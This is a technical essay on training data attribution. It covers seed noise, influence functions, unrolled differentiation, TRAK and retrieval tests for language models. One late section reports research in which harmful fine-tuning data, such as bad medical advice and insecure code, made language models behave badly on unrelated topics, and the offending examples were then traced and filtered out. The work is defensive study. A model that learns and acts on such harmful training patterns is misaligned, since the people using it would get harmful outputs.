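Suppose the loss on a test example varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing a point raises its average by 0.0001. Someone trains m models with the point and m without it, all with independent seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/m). To bring this down to half the effect, 0.00005, m has to be

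2 × (0.01 / 0.00005)² = 80,000.

Measuring the effect of one deletion to this modest precision would take 160,000 training runs.

Noise also limits how well any method can score in a test. Suppose the true effects vary across training points with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the test uses one pair of runs for each point. Perfect predictions would have an expected correlation of about 0.007 with the measured effects. With 80,000 pairs per point, it would be 0.89. A near-zero correlation in a test with one pair per point is therefore only weak evidence against the influence estimate.

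Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small overparameterised network to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients, and predicted the effects of single deletions by differentiating through the training run. The correlation with individual retrained models was close to zero, but it rose towards 90 per cent when they averaged over several hundred seeds. The dataset has only about a thousand points, so a deletion matters much more than it would among millions. The test also didn't use the influence estimate itself.

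Sharing seeds between the two arms can reduce the number of runs. If the paired models' losses have correlation c across seeds, the number of pairs needed falls from 80,000 to 80,000 × (1 − c). A correlation of 0.99 reduces it to 800, and 0.9999 reduces it to 8. If the runs are deterministic, a single pair measures the same-seed effect without noise, although that effect may be far from the average, as in the two-point example.

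Shared seeds fail when the paired runs drift apart. If the program shuffles n − 1 points instead of n, the same seed produces different batches from the first step. Keeping the removed point in its batches with a weight of zero avoids this. Parallel hardware can also add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which causes tiny rounding differences. More seriously, training can amplify a small difference even when every batch is the same.

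### How a small change grows during training

Let ε again be the share of its weight that point i has lost, and let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t training steps change with ε. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient of L − εℓᵢ. Differentiating that step with respect to ε gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + ηgₜ,

where Hₜ is the Hessian and gₜ the gradient of point i's loss at step t. With small batches, Hₜ comes from the current batch, and the last term appears only when that batch contains point i.

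In a direction where the curvature q and the gradient component c stay constant, the change r settles at c/q, the influence estimate, if q is positive and the learning rate η is small enough. If q is zero, r grows by ηc at every step. If q is negative, each step multiplies the change so far by 1 + η|q|. With η = 0.1 and q = −0.1, this factor is 1.01 per step, which compounds to about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

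Schioppa and colleagues used this kind of analysis to examine five assumptions behind influence methods. Two concern TracIn, which sums products of gradients at saved checkpoints without using the Hessian.

| Assumption | Difficulty | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity makes the final parameters a function of the point's weight | Network losses aren't convex | An invertible Hessian is enough near the trained model |
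| The Hessian can be inverted stably | Their ResNet had an eigenvalue of about −5, against damping of about 0.0001 | Use only the directions with the largest eigenvalues |
| The path of training doesn't matter | Retraining may end elsewhere | Follow the path, as TracIn tries to |
| The effects of separate steps simply add up | Changing one step changes all later ones | Include the term −ηHₜrₜ, which TracIn omits |
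| The final parameters change in proportion to the change in weight | The change can grow throughout training | No general remedy, so limit the number of steps |

For the last assumption, they prove a bound on the distance between the original and the reweighted run. If S is the sum of the learning rates so far, the distance is at most

CεS(1 + e^(2AS)),

where Cε bounds the change in the gradient due to the reweighting and A bounds how fast the loss and its gradient can change with the parameters. The exponential appears in the bound even when the loss is convex and the runs stay close together. So the theorem allows rapid divergence but doesn't establish it, and the case that it happens in networks depends on experiments.

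The experiments used BERT, a language model fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews, and a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Training continued from an intermediate checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 training points. Both runs used the same batches and random choices. The distance between the two runs grew exponentially with the total learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly.

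They then tested whether influence scores could predict the result. They chose 32 training points and 16 test points, computed the scores at a checkpoint, and continued training with slightly less weight on one training point at a time. At each step they correlated the scores with the actual differences in test loss. For BERT the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet it was never as high and declined steadily. The correlation also faded for T5, another language model.

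From this, Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence methods can predict only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake. The evidence is strong for scores from a single checkpoint, which contain no information about the path that training takes afterwards. It is weaker for first-order prediction in general, because a derivative computed along the whole path can grow very large and still be accurate. Schioppa and colleagues also used a large reweighting, subtracting a hundredth of the point's loss at every step. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, deleting one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images subtracts only 1/50,000 of its loss per step on average, so a first-order prediction of a real deletion should stay accurate for longer.

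They still defend using influence functions to correct a model's mistakes with a little fine-tuning. For a misclassified example, they find the 50 training points that most support the wrong prediction, change those points' labels to the correct answer for the example, and fine-tune for at most 50 steps. On the film reviews, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random points from the wrongly predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose by only 2 per cent. A variant that gave more weight to the points that most opposed the wrong prediction worked on the reviews but not on CIFAR-10, where only 54 per cent of those points had the desired label.

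### Differentiating through the training run

If the estimate should describe a model trained from scratch, the natural method is unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the training procedure itself. It doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it accounts for the learning rate, the optimiser and when each point appeared. Calculating the derivative directly is computationally demanding because it requires the model's state at every training step.

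Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, approximate the derivative with a method called SOURCE. Their target is the average effect over random batch orders, starting from fixed initial parameters. They divide training into a few segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. The recursion for r then becomes a geometric series. For a segment of K steps, the multiplier on a gradient component with curvature q (for the average loss) is approximately

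(1 − e^(−ηKq)) / q.

In steep directions this is close to 1/q, as in the undamped influence estimate. In flat directions it approaches ηK, because the parameters can move only so far in K steps. A damped inverse with damping 1/(ηK) behaves in much the same way. For 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the multipliers are:

| Curvature | From 100 steps of training | From damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
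| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | 11.1 |

The damped influence estimate is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. We can then also interpret damping as accounting for the limited length of training, which suggests a value for the damping that would otherwise need tuning.

When training has several segments, later ones partly erase the effects of earlier ones. Another 100 steps at the same learning rate multiply an existing change in the parameters by e^(−10), or about 0.00005, in directions where the curvature is 1, and by 0.99 where it is 0.001. A point that appears only in an early segment therefore affects the final parameters mainly in low-curvature directions. The ordinary influence estimate can't represent this, because it treats the final parameters as optimal for the data from all segments together.

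SOURCE needs gradients and EK-FAC curvature at each saved checkpoint. With the six checkpoints used in most of the experiments, it takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. The networks tested had between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. When Bae and colleagues removed random subsets and averaged over repeated retraining, SOURCE had a higher LDS than the other methods on nearly every task. Its advantage was greatest for models trained for only three epochs and for models trained on one dataset and then another. Removing a single point instead of a subset sharply lowered the correlations for every method, as one would expect if seed noise is much larger than the effect of the removal.

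In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) change which model the estimate refers to instead of averaging over training noise. They argue that if the same data can produce different models, no function of the data can predict which one will appear, so part of the error is irreducible. They therefore fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, and predict how this specific model would have turned out with different weights on the training points. With same-seed retraining, the irreducible error is zero.

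MAGIC computes the derivative of one output with respect to every training point's weight, without approximating the curvature. It starts from the gradient of the output at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps. At each step it records how the output depends on the weights of the points in that batch, then carries the remaining dependence back to the previous step. Storing the state at every step would take too much memory, so the procedure keeps a few and recomputes the rest (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026). For T training steps, this takes T + T log T steps of computation and memory proportional to log T.

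In practice, each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much less than TRAK or EK-FAC needed. But a thousand test examples would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the computation for the other methods hardly grows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the problem of recovering the derivatives for many test examples at once.

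MAGIC's predictions agree very closely with retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1 per cent of the training data and report an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted losses of the right size, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the test used one fixed seed and the other methods are designed to predict average behaviour over seeds.

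MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a point's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes had to modify them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't account for the data used in those steps.

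An exact derivative still isn't an exact prediction of a deletion. MAGIC extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change in weight, just as the influence estimate does, and its LDS fell as the removed share rose towards 20 per cent. The two-point example shows that a single deletion can be too large a change as well. Suppose that training starts at θ₀ = 0 and takes infinitely small steps, and let the training time be the sum of the learning rates. Removing point 1 and retraining from the same start for the same time changes its prediction as follows:

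| Training time | Prediction from the exact derivative | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.152 | −0.169 |
| 1 | −0.154 | −0.518 |
| 5 | −0.002 | −0.500 |

Early in training, the derivative captures 90 per cent of the effect. As the model approaches an exact fit, the derivative falls to zero, just as the influence estimate did when the penalty weakened. So differentiating through training can satisfy premise 4 for a fixed seed without removing the error from premise 2.

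MAGIC's results indicate that this error was small for random subsets in the networks tested, but they don't rule out a large error for individual points with high leverage. A random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and the effect of the typical ones could hide a large error on an unusual one.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Because training is random, a given dataset produces a probability distribution over models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask how that distribution would change if a training point were absent. The shift in its mean is the average effect over seeds, but its spread could change too. In a one-dimensional regression, they found a training point whose removal hardly changed the average prediction at a test input but made predictions vary much more between runs.

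They also offer a new justification for the influence estimate. They start from the recursion for rₜ and ask where it ends up after very long training. Their theorem doesn't require a convex loss or a unique minimum, but it has these conditions:

1. The Hessian and the removed point's gradient are bounded and change at a limited rate.
2. The learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
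3. The parameters and the derivative r stay bounded throughout training.
4. The run approaches local minima, not saddle points.
5. At those minima, the removed point's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
6. Every nonzero curvature at the minima exceeds some positive constant.
7. Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges quickly and uniformly.

Under these conditions, r approaches H⁺gᵢ plus some vector in the flat directions, where the curvature is zero. The pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts the positive curvature and ignores the flat directions. The proof examines the recursion in a single direction. If the curvature in that direction is positive, r settles at the influence estimate. In a flat direction nothing pulls r back, so its component there depends on the history of the run and may never settle.

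The third condition excludes the kind of sustained growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured, so it assumes away much of the difficulty. Ordinary training also ends after a finite number of steps. To check the limit, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared unrolled differentiation with the influence estimate on the concrete data. The correlation between the changes the two methods predicted reached about 90 per cent late in training, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. The component in the flat directions, which the influence estimate omits, contributed very little to the predicted changes in outputs.

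For a single network with a fixed seed, the theorem supports only the claim that the influence estimate approximates how that run's final parameters would respond to a tiny change in the point's weight, except along the flat directions. To approximate the distribution of models trained without the point, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose training many networks and shifting each one's parameters by its own influence estimate.

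A method can predict the distribution of outputs correctly and still be wrong about the individual networks. Suppose two equally likely seeds give outputs 0 and 1, and removing a training point swaps them. The distribution stays the same, so a method that predicts no change is right about the distribution but wrong by 1 for each network. Tests that compare distributions therefore can't validate a claim about what one deployed model would have output if it had been trained without that point.

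The theorem also does not ensure that the influence estimate correctly predicts the distribution across seeds when the model fits its data exactly. In the two-point example, every seed gives a prediction of 1 for point 1 before the deletion. Afterwards, if each initial parameter has mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, the predictions have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The derivative through training and the influence estimate agree in the limit of long training, as expected from the theorem, but both are zero, so they predict no change in the mean or the spread.

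A second theorem in the same paper models the trained parameters by a Boltzmann distribution, which gives models with lower loss higher probability. As this distribution concentrates on the global minima, the influence estimate gives the best small shift for approximating the distribution after a training point is slightly reweighted. Among other things, the theorem assumes that the loss on that point is the same at every global minimum. This is true for squared loss with an exact fit, because the loss on the point is then zero at every minimum. But removing the point creates new minima where the loss on it isn't zero, and the theorem doesn't cover these because it only applies to slight reweighting.

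In other experiments, influence functions were used to choose MNIST images to remove, and retraining without them confirmed that the network's output varied less between runs. A broader test removed 20 random subsets in turn, each 10 per cent of the data, and retrained with 50 seeds for each. In this test, only unrolled differentiation ranked the subsets well by their effect on the variance.

### Influence at different stages of training

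The final parameters may also be the wrong place to measure a training point's effect. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network learns broad distinctions first, such as between animals and plants, and finer ones later, such as between mammals and birds.

The dog example's effect on the loss for the other examples was measured throughout training. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn the sparrow example. Once the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. The influence changed sign, and it peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

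Lee and colleagues obtained this pattern from the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues and from an exact analysis of the network. They then retrained without the dog and compared the losses at each stage, which gave a similar pattern. The patterns agreed in timing and sign, but the dataset was very small, so one example was a large share of it. The agreement is therefore little evidence about the size of single-point effects in large datasets. Lee and colleagues also report that, in language models, the influence of some kinds of token, such as delimiters, changes suddenly at known stages of development. That finding rests on influence measurements, which are less direct evidence than retraining.

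Another experiment with the small network removed an example for only a short period of training. The effect on the loss was largest when that period coincided with the peak in the example's measured influence. An estimate from the final checkpoint can't identify such a period. SOURCE can identify it roughly, by treating each segment separately, and MAGIC's backward pass calculates each training step's contribution before adding them up.

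## Ranking training points and predicting the removal of groups

Some users of influence functions only want to know which training points to inspect first, or which large part of the data to drop. Inaccurate influence estimates can still be useful to them if the ranking is mostly correct.

### When the order survives

In a model with a linear score and quadratic loss, the influence estimate for a point is 1 − h times the true effect, where h is the point's leverage. Take two points whose removal changes some output by a and b, with a larger than b and both positive. The estimates put them in the right order only if

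a/b > (1 − h_b) / (1 − h_a).

Suppose two training points have true effects of 1.0 and 0.9 and leverages of 0.8 and 0.1. Their influence estimates are 0.2 and 0.81, which reverses the order. The first point would rank higher only if its true effect were more than 4.5 times that of the second, but it is only 1.1 times as large.

When all points have the same leverage, the condition always holds. If leverages range from 0.1 to 0.3, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, so any two points whose effects differ by more than 29 per cent keep their order. This helps explain why the influence estimates in the simulations by Zou and colleagues ordered most pairs correctly despite being far too small. Two points with effects of opposite sign never swap places, because 1 − h is positive. The estimate is more likely to misorder a pair when one point has much higher leverage than the other.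 It moves high-leverage points down the list, and these are unusual examples, which people searching for influential data often hope to find.

In networks the errors don't follow this formula, but a cruder condition still applies. If every estimate equals the true effect times the same positive constant c, plus an error of magnitude at most E, then the estimates rank two points correctly whenever their true effects differ by more than 2E/c. A few points with very large effects can therefore stay at the top of the list even if the order of the rest is close to random.

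### Removing large random groups

The LDS adds up the scores of many points, but if the true effects also add up, this does not average out errors in the individual scores. Over random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs then equals the correlation between estimated and true effects across the individual points.

Removing a group does increase the size of the effect relative to seed noise. In the earlier example, the seed noise of 0.01 was a hundred times the effect of a typical deletion. With 50,000 training points and the same spread of effects, the choice of a random half changes the loss by about 0.0001 × √50,000 / 2, or 0.011, which is slightly more than the noise. Perfect scores would then have a correlation of 0.75 with single runs and 0.93 with averages over five seeds.

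However, scores can achieve a high LDS on random halves and still be wrong about single deletions. If a training set contains two identical images, either of which is enough to lower the loss on a test image by 0.2, removing one changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero. In a random half of the data, an image's twin is missing about half the time, so including the image lowers the loss by 0.1 on average. The best scores for predicting the loss on random halves are therefore 0.1 for each image, and the correct leave-one-out scores of zero do worse.

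### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict the outputs of models trained on subsets. It replaces the network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good deletion formula. For a classifier, the output f is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the probability that the network gives that class. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the logistic loss even when there are many classes. The method has five steps:

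1. Approximate f by a linear function of the parameters around the trained network. Each example's gradient ∇f now acts as its feature vector.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it from one entry per parameter to k entries. Inner products between gradients stay roughly the same.
3. Score training point i for an example x as φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), where φ is a shortened gradient and Φ stacks those of all the training points.
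4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. Cross-validation picks the cut-off that gives the highest LDS.

A full Newton step would also weight each point by its curvature and divide by one minus its leverage. Park and colleagues left both out because neither changed the results much, so the third step is an influence estimate on the simplified model. The projection is a likely reason they made little difference. Without a penalty, the leverages in the projected regression add up to k, so with k = 4,000 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 they average 0.08. The regression has fewer parameters than training points, even though the network may have far more. Premise 2 therefore mostly holds for the regression, but this is not evidence that it holds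 for the network.

In their main test, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of about 0.36 using 100 trained networks, well above earlier influence methods but well below the maximum of 1. They also compared TRAK with datamodels, which obtain scores by training thousands of networks on random subsets and fitting a regression to their outputs. Among training points with nonzero datamodel weights, the rank correlation with the datamodel scores was 0.26 for TRAK and 0.03 for ordinary influence functions. In this test, TRAK therefore recovered more of the ordering that best predicts the results of training on random subsets than ordinary influence functions, which recovered almost none.

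### A theory of preserved rankings

Tong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*, work out how much error each of TRAK's approximations adds. They study a single trained model, without the averaging and thresholding, and they keep the leverage correction that the implementation drops. They assume that the labels come from a model of the same form with true parameters β*, and that:

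- the features and the output gradients rarely take extreme values;
- near the trained parameters, the training loss curves upwards in every direction, by comparable amounts;
- the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the model's output;
- ‖β*‖² is well below n, the number of training points.

Up to constants and slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

| Quantity | Point's effect on its own prediction | Point's effect on an unrelated example |
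|---|---|---|
| True effect | ‖β*‖²/n | at most ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from linearising the model | at most ‖β*‖²/n | at most ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from the Newton step | at most ‖β*‖²/n^1.5 | at most ‖β*‖/n^1.5 |

The Newton step adds almost no error, but linearising the model can add an error as large as the effect being predicted. Linearisation replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. When the labels are noisy and the model doesn't fit them exactly, the dropped part of the Hessian can be as large as the Gauss-Newton matrix.

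The ranking stays partly correct because the true effects differ so much in size. With a million training points and ‖β*‖ = 100, a point's effect on its own prediction is of order 0.01 and its effect on an unrelated example is of order 0.0001. Errors that double or halve these numbers still leave them far apart. But such errors can easily swap two points whose effects are similar, so the theory supports separating strong influences from weak ones but not ordering the points within either group.

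Projecting to k dimensions narrows the gap between the two kinds of effect, reducing their ratio to order ‖β*‖√(k/d), where d is the number of parameters. In the same example with d = 100,000, projecting to 1,000 dimensions lowers the ratio from 100 to 10, and projecting to 10 dimensions lowers it to about 1. Tong and colleagues conclude that k must be much larger than d/‖β*‖². In simulations with 200 parameters, the two kinds of effect became hard to tell apart at k = 50.

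They also tested the first and third steps on CIFAR-10, using logistic regression on images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They compared the linearised effects of removing each of 100 training images on 100 test images with the true effects from exact retraining, and found a correlation of 0.92. The training image with the largest positive effect was the same in both rankings for 68 of the 100 test images, and the two top tens shared 74 per cent of their members, against 10 per cent expected by chance. However, the two rankings did not have the same top five in the same order for any test image.

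This evidence doesn't cover overparameterised networks. The model had 1,728 parameters and 50,000 training points, which gives an average leverage of about 0.03. The theorems require the output gradients alone to give positive curvature in every direction, and n gradients can do so in at most n directions. Tong and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer can meet their assumptions, but only if it has no more parameters than training points. Keeping ‖β*‖² well below n also pushes every leverage towards zero, which rules out the reversals described above. The "related" case in the theorems is a training point's effect on its own prediction, whereas users usually ask about a new example that only resembles some of the training data.

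### Retrieving sentences with a known property

For language models, a common test is whether the top-ranked training examples look relevant. *Under the Influence* describes a controlled version of this test. In each experiment, one GPT-2-type model was trained on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property. The property was one that people can detect in text, either a grammatical construction or a fact. The corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

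Each grammatical test used a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers kept only the pairs on which the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model did not. They scored each of five million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

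They compared three ways of handling curvature. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from the spread of the gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model at all. The largest models gave these results:

| Property | Share of top ten with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
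| "There are few cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives ("himself") | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was generally the weakest. Reflexives are easy for BM25 because the two sentences differ in a single informative word. Subtracting the incorrect sentence hurts BM25's performance on facts, because only the name of the answer is left to search for. It did much better when ranked on the correct sentence alone. Outside such experiments, nobody has a matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Without the subtraction, the influence rankings for reflexives and negation words became much less useful,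 while the other rankings changed little.

Many of the retrieved sentences without the property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 per cent, overlapping with these groups. *Under the Influence* traces the fragments to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short sentence. That step also discards the size of each effect, so the scores can't predict how large the effect of a deletion would be.

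The retraining in this experiment measured the effect of removing all the sentences with a property together. Removing every sentence with a negation word of this kind lowered the largest model's accuracy on that construction from 86 to 54 per cent, so those sentences clearly mattered as a group. The experiment did not test removing only the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest. A model may have seen thousands of similar sentences, in which case removing ten would change very little, however relevant they look.

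Retrieval tests can also penalise an accurate influence method. On Wikipedia, removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. The filtered model lost 261 of the 3,221 facts tested, which implies that it gained roughly 160 others. The researchers attribute such gains to removing competing answers, but they trained with a single seed and shuffled the two corpora independently, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. If a model can still get most of its facts right without the sentences that state them, an accurate method shouldn't always rank those sentences first.

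### Removing what the scores select

Park and colleagues ran the missing test on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short texts labelled with the facts they state. BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that stated a given fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct text always comes first, was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for TRAK. They then removed the selected texts and trained again, averaging over 50 queries and eight models:

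| Texts removed before retraining | Fall in accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Texts labelled as stating the fact | 12% |
| Best BM25 matches | 10% |

The method that was worse at retrieval found the texts that mattered more for the model's behaviour. This may be because the model combines facts from several texts. For example, it can answer which country has the largest pyramid after training on one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt, even though neither text states the answer.

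TRAK also passed a removal test on a model that matches images with captions. Removing the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores for a given image-caption pair, under half a per cent of the data, lowered the pair's similarity by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair lowered it by 0.11. These results are direct evidence that TRAK can pick out influential groups, but they don't measure how well it predicts the effect of removing any one member.

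*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to a broad trait instead of a single answer. The usual influence formula starts from the gradient of the loss on one test example, and they argue that this favours training examples with similar wording. They replace that gradient with the gradient of ⟨v, a(x)⟩, where a(x) is the model's internal activation on a test prompt and v is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil". They leave the inverse Hessian and the training gradient unchanged.

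One study fine-tuned two language models with seven or eight billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers ranked the examples, retrained the models without the highest-scoring ones or on those alone, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. Removing the top examples made the models substantially less "evil" in every setting. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent could make them worse than training on everything. With a dataset of insecure code, the rating was near 1 out of 100 after training on all the data and about ten times as high after training on the selected part.

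Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all of these datasets, though their abstract calls the two comparable. The two methods' scores correlated at only about 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets, so they can't both be close to the leave-one-out ranking. Even so, both methods selected groups whose removal had the intended effect.

An even simpler method, the vector filter, did well on real data. It scores a training example by the inner product of v with the model's activation on that example, so it needs no gradients or Hessian. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. On a public collection of assistant conversations, fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about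 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of the data that the filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" rating of 0.8. However, the filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were unlike the test prompts, as with mistakes in school mathematics, where the gradient-based methods were more reliable.

### How much accuracy each use needs

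Bae and colleagues used the PBRF to argue that influence scores can be useful even if they don't approximate leave-one-out retraining. For very large networks, there are few other ways to study individual training examples. Researchers can use the scores to generate hypotheses. Grosse and colleagues, for example, found that training text mentioning two things in one order had little influence on outputs that mentioned them in the reverse order. Later experiments confirmed that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

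Sceptics object that this success came from a separate experiment, and that without one a high score doesn't establish a cause, even if it matches the PBRF. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about which training points to examine and the second is about what one can then conclude about them. Which view matters more depends on what the scores are used for.

Finding mislabelled data needs the least accuracy, because the scores only have to rank wrong labels above most of the correct ones, and a person can then check each label. When Bae and colleagues changed a tenth of the labels in MNIST, about 60 per cent of the changed labels belonged to the tenth of images with the largest estimated influence on their own loss.

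Selecting training data requires ranking groups correctly, since the user will keep or drop thousands of examples together. Errors of scale are harmless, and so are most errors about single points. Testing how a selection affects a retrained model takes one training run per candidate selection (or a few, to average over seeds), not one per example. The comparison should include a random selection of the same size and a method that needs little compute, such as the vector filter, because beating the random selection doesn't show that the inverse Hessian contributed anything.

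Explaining a single output is much more demanding. Claiming that a model would have answered differently without certain documents requires knowing the sign and size of their joint effect, and that effect must be large enough to change the answer. A ranking provides neither the sign nor the size, and a high LDS over random halves of the data is weak evidence about a few chosen documents. The direct test is to retrain without those documents, over several seeds, and compare the result with removing the same number of random ones. When the model is too large to retrain, the top-ranked documents remain candidates for an explanation.
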